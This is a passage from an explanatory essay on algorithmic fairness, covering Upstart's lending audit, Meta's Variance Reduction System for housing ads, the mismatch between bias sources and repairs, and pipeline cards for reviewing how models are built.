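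In its final report, Relman Colfax warned that a company that requires a fairer model to be as accurate as its existing one may rarely, if ever, adopt it, because the existing model has already been tuned to do well on the chosen measure. Upstart rejected the monitor's standard but accepted most of its other advice. It agreed to look for alternatives whenever a group's impact ratio fell below 0.90. It also developed its own technique, in which a second model detects disparities and sends feedback to the first to reduce them. In a release about the final report, Upstart said this approach could substantially reduce approval disparities, but the monitor did not check the claim.

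### Meta's change to housing advertisements

An advertiser on Facebook chooses who is eligible to see an advertisement, and Meta's auction determines who actually sees it. Each time there is space for one, Meta compares the competing advertisements by

total value = bid × estimated chance of the desired action + quality score

where the desired action might be a click. If the software predicts that women are more likely than men to click on an advertisement for a flat, women will tend to see it more often, even if the landlord wanted to reach everyone.

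In 2022 Meta settled a case with the US Department of Justice over alleged discrimination in housing advertisements. It agreed to build what it calls the Variance Reduction System, which Imana, Shen and colleagues (2025), in *External Evaluation of Discrimination Mitigation Efforts in Meta's Ad Delivery*, describe and test. Variance has a special meaning here:

variance = ½ × Σ |group's eligible share − group's delivered share|

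The delivered share is the group's share of the advertisement's impressions, which are the times it appears on someone's screen. The eligible share is the group's share of all impressions, from any advertiser, that the eligible audience received over the past 30 days. If men have an eligible share of 50% but receive 40% of the advertisement's impressions, the variance is ½ × (0.1 + 0.1) = 0.1. While an advertisement is running, Meta's system measures the variance and raises or lowers bids to bring the two shares closer together.

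Under the settlement, 91.7% of housing advertisements with at least 1,000 impressions must have a variance by gender of no more than 10%, and 81% must meet the same limit by race. Meta estimates race from surnames and zip codes.

Timmaraju, Zeng and colleagues at Meta (2023) report in *Towards Fairness in Personalized Ads Using Impression Variance Aware Reinforcement Learning* that the system significantly improved this measure and that Meta applies it to housing advertisements for all users in the United States. Meta later voluntarily extended it to job and credit advertisements.

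This repair works by its own measure, but its success is weak evidence about the cause. Raising bids for men will show an advertisement to more men whether they had been seeing it less because of Meta's click predictions or because other advertisers were paying more to reach them.

### A smaller gap with fewer people reached

Imana and colleagues ran real advertisements in pairs, one with Meta's system and one without. The system reduced variance but raised the cost of reaching each person, so advertisers reached fewer people for the same money. This disadvantages both landlords and employers with fixed budgets and the people who no longer see their advertisements.

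The settlement allows this because its variance measure is based on impressions, not people. Suppose 600 women and 400 men each see an advertisement once, and women and men each make up half of the eligible audience. Meta could reduce the variance from 0.1 to zero by showing the advertisement to 100 fewer women and twice to 100 of the men. Each sex would then have 500 impressions, but the advertisement would reach 100 fewer women and no additional men.

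The targets also count every advertisement equally, however many people it reaches. Suppose 92 small advertisements have 2,000 impressions each and eight large ones have a million each. Meta could meet the gender target by correcting only the small ones, which account for about 2% of all impressions. Imana and colleagues show that the terms permit this, but that is not evidence that Meta does it.

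The outside reviewer that checks Meta's compliance would probably not notice either problem. It recalculates the variance from totals that Meta supplies, runs no test advertisements, and receives no information about costs. Meta proposes the reviewer, subject to the Justice Department's consent, and pays it.

Imana and colleagues also tested a method based on splitting an advertisement's budget. It reached more people in every group than Meta's system did and cost advertisers less, so fairness did not require reaching fewer people. They therefore attribute the reduced reach to how Meta built its system, although the settlement's terms allowed it.

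### Matching the repair to the source of bias

De-Arteaga and colleagues match the remedy to the source of the bias. For example, they advise revisiting how the problem was formulated when recorded outcomes are biased. The table applies this reasoning to the other sources on their list and adds a plausible repair that would fail to address each one.

| Source of bias | Repair that addresses it | Repair that would miss it |
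|---|---|---|
| Sampling bias | Collect records from the people left out | Collect more records from the same convenient source |
| Features that predict poorly for a group | Find features that work for that group | Ask more people the same uninformative question |
| Biased recorded outcomes | Choose a different target | Equalise error rates measured against the same outcomes |
| An objective that favours the majority | Give errors on the smaller group more weight | Collect a larger representative sample |
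| A prejudiced task | Redefine the task or abandon it | Make the predictions more accurate |
| Uneven use of the recommendations | Change how people adopt or override them | Adjust the scores and leave their use alone |

Equalising measured error rates is especially risky when the target is wrong. This kind of repair is a fairness constraint, a rule that the model must satisfy during or after training. Suppose 100 people from each of two groups apply for a job, and 50 in each group would do it well. Managers would rate all 50 of these good workers highly in group A, but only 30 in group B. A model based on a sound skills test selects 40 of the good workers in each group and nobody else, so it treats the groups equally.

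If an analyst checks the model against the managers' ratings instead, it will appear to violate equalized odds. In group A, the model selects nobody whom the managers would rate as poor. If the managers' mistakes are unrelated to the test, the 40 people it selects from group B include 16 good workers whom the managers would underrate. The analyst will count these 16 as errors, giving a false positive rate of 23% for group B (16 out of 70) and zero for group A.

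The analyst could satisfy the constraint by rejecting those 16 people. The measured error rates would then match, but the model would select 40 good workers from group A and only 24 from group B. The repair alone would lower the impact ratio from 1 to 0.6. Black and colleagues cite research in which enforcing a fairness measure on data with biased labels made models less fair even by that same measure.

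Constraints that ignore the target can also mislead. At the hospital that predicted cost, Black patients already qualified automatically for extra care at a higher rate than white patients. A constraint requiring equal selection rates would have reduced the number of Black patients in the programme, even though their health records showed it should have been much higher.

### The case for examining the whole system

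In 2019 Andrew Selbst and colleagues introduced the term "framing trap" for a mistake that comes from abstraction, computer scientists' habit of studying one component without its surroundings. Narayanan explains that leaving out the social and organisational context produces a neat technical problem. But the outcome for a job applicant or patient depends on that context, so solving the technical problem may not help them.

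Dolata and colleagues (2022), whom De-Arteaga and colleagues cite, treat algorithms as part of a sociotechnical system, in which technical and social parts affect each other. If recruiters distrust a tool's recommendations for one group and override them, their decisions become next year's training data, and the retrained tool gives them different recommendations. A researcher who measured the tool's bias separately from the recruiters' would be measuring two things that keep changing each other.

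Black and colleagues offer a more practical version of the argument. When a model produces a disparity, they recommend that a team list the choices at every stage that could have caused it, change the most likely cause and measure again. The team repeats this until the result is acceptable, then keeps monitoring the system in use.

Narayanan wants researchers to study what he calls algorithmic bureaucracies, whole organisations that make decisions partly by algorithm. He cites Megan Stevenson's finding that Kentucky's bail tool benefited white defendants more than Black defendants. Within any one county, release increased similarly for both groups. The difference arose because judges in mostly white rural counties became more lenient than judges in racially mixed cities.

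For example, suppose release rates rise by 20 percentage points in rural counties and by 5 in cities, for both Black and white defendants. If 80% of white defendants and 20% of Black defendants live in rural counties, the average increase is 17 points for white defendants and 8 for Black defendants. Changing the scores would be the wrong repair, because the gap comes from rural and city judges responding to them differently.

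### Reviewing the pipeline and studying the institution

A complete review of how a company built and used its model can still miss important decisions made outside the model. Relman Colfax points out that lenders increasingly direct marketing at people who are likely to qualify. Suppose 500 of 1,000 people in group A would qualify for a loan, and 300 of 1,000 in group B. If everyone applies, the approval rates are 50% and 30%, an impact ratio of 0.6. Now suppose the lender's marketing attracts everyone who would qualify and only a few others, so 550 people from group A and 330 from group B apply. Both approval rates are now about 91% and the ratio is 1, but the same 500 people in group A and 300 in group B get loans.

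An institution also decides how much to spend on prediction. Suppose an agency has $100,000 for places on an assistance programme that cost $1,000 each. With a simple rule for choosing people, 60% of the places go to those who need them most. A better model would raise this to 70% but cost $20,000, leaving money for 80 places instead of 100. The agency would help 60 of the neediest people with the simple rule and 56 with the better model. Narayanan cites research by Juan Carlos Perdomo showing that, under certain conditions, expanding a programme does more good than improving its predictions. Reviewers who examine the pipeline and take the budget as fixed would not consider this trade-off.

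Some failures, such as the lack of an appeal process, are unrelated to a model's accuracy or the gap between groups, so equalizing error rates would not fix them. In the Netherlands, an automated system accused people of welfare fraud, and the resulting scandal led the government to resign in 2021. Narayanan includes this system among those that often relied on flawed data and gave people no chance to appeal.

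Organisations may also be unable to state their goals in advance, as a model requires. Narayanan draws on the political scientist Charles Lindblom, who argued in 1959 that officials discover what they value by choosing between particular policies. They may not know how much accuracy they would give up for speed until they have to choose. The CarCorp team had a similar difficulty and kept revising its target during the project. Narayanan therefore suggests that organisations may have to keep discussing their goals while they build and test a model.

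### The case for testing the model alone

Critics of the whole-system approach can point to real advantages of narrower tests. Counting approvals by group takes little work, and another person can repeat the calculation. Bias is also easier to measure in one central model than in the decisions of hundreds of recruiters. Disparate-impact law also gives such measurements legal weight. Imana and colleagues could identify the flaws in the terms of Meta's settlement because the terms were precise. A promise to consider the whole system would have been much harder to check.

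A wider inquiry may also never end. A model may reproduce managers' ratings, which reflect how the company trained its managers, and that training may reflect attitudes in the surrounding society. Each explanation could be true, but each is harder for the company to act on than the one before. The review of Upstart covered little beyond the lending model, yet it lasted more than three years, and a model update made its main finding out of date. The review would have taken even longer if it had included marketing, customer service and debt collection.

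Responsibility can also become harder to assign. Upstart supplies a model, and its partner banks influence prices and approval cutoffs. Meta runs the auction, and advertisers write the ads and choose the audience. If everyone involved shares the blame for a disparity, each can wait for the others to act.

Narayanan accepts some of these points. He writes that critics who took a structural approach engaged less with technical details, which limited them to blunt questions such as whether to build a system at all. He also acknowledges that it is hard to test whether small repairs delay larger reforms. Some disputes would remain even after a perfect investigation. In his view, democratic politics should decide how far Amazon should go to offset the effects of past segregation on its delivery map.

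These objections are a good reason to make an obvious repair without first studying the entire institution. They are a weaker reason for examining only the model, since the health-care algorithm would have passed a check against its own target, and Meta's system improved on its measure while reaching fewer people. A company can start with the measured disparity and widen the search only if a repair fails or the measure may not reflect what happens to people. It can keep responsibility clear by putting a named person in charge of each stage.

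### Where researchers and companies look for bias

Most research has concentrated on the model. Black and colleagues collected about 1,000 papers on fairness, mostly from 2018 to 2022, and found that about 300 dealt with a specific source of bias in the pipeline. The largest share of these concerned statistical modelling, especially ways to reduce bias at that stage. Much less work covered problem formulation, deployment or the earlier decision whether to build a system.

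Only 52 of the papers, about 17%, offered a way to measure whether a particular choice would make a system unfair. None offered a technique for correcting the bias that people introduce when they work with a model. The survey searched for words such as "fairness" and "disparity", so it may have missed fieldwork that describes the same problems in other terms.

The evidence about companies is less systematic. Black and colleagues report from their own experience that practitioners often choose whichever repair is convenient, such as removing sensitive attributes, rebalancing the data, adding a fairness constraint or adjusting the model's outputs. Relman Colfax writes that many financial institutions have staff remove features that look legally risky. It considers this practice useful but insufficient without statistical tests. Common fairness-testing software measures gaps in a model's predictions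 but does not trace them to the stage where they arose.

These accounts suggest that companies mostly apply fairness tools after choosing the target and before staff start using the scores. They don't show how common this is. That would require a survey of which tools companies use at each stage. The interviews by Boufaied and colleagues suggest that many companies may use none.

### Pipeline cards

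Black and colleagues designed pipeline cards, a list of questions for each stage of a project, to make a wider review manageable. The first questions are whether a predictive model is a good solution, what the alternatives are and whether the organisation can maintain it. Later ones cover how the target relates to the real goal, who is missing from the data, how the team chose between models, and how freely staff can depart from the recommendations. The last stage covers monitoring, including what would make the organisation shut the system down and how people can challenge a decision.

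Suppose a lender approves 57% of non-Hispanic applicants and 51% of Hispanic applicants, an impact ratio of 0.89. The card includes a question about whether records are linked equally well for every group. Black and colleagues warn that software can mishandle surnames with several parts, and that dropping records with special characters may exclude names with accents. The lender checks and finds that it fails to match 15% of Hispanic applicants and 5% of others to their credit files. It automatically refuses anyone without a match.

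Among applicants with a match, the lender approves 60% of each group, so the failed matches account for the entire gap. If the lender repairs the matching and approves the newly matched applicants at the same rate, it will approve 60% of each group overall. A search through different feature sets would probably have missed the matching problem, because the excluded applicants never reached the model.

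Most disparities will have less obvious causes. For each suspected cause, the team should write down how it could produce this particular gap and which data would show that it didn't. It can then start with the easiest check, make one change at a time and measure the result on new records. It should also test the repairs together, since one can interfere with another. Black and colleagues cite a study in which a sampling method meant to correct underrepresentation made models less fair when the labels were biased.

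A team can also complete a card without learning much. It might write that its target is valid because everyone in the meeting agreed, or that human oversight will catch mistakes. The cards include some suggested tests, such as comparing several possible targets, but someone has to obtain the data and run them. The people who fill in a card may also lack the authority to abandon the project or change the budget, even if their answers suggest the company should.

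When Black and colleagues introduced pipeline cards in 2023, they were still testing them with practitioners and students, and no published trial had shown that the cards work. They also found no study of whether datasheets, an older set of questions for people who create datasets, prevent problems in real projects. A useful trial of pipeline cards would give each team a working system with a known fault, give cards to only some of the teams, and count how many teams in each group found the fault and chose a repair that worked.
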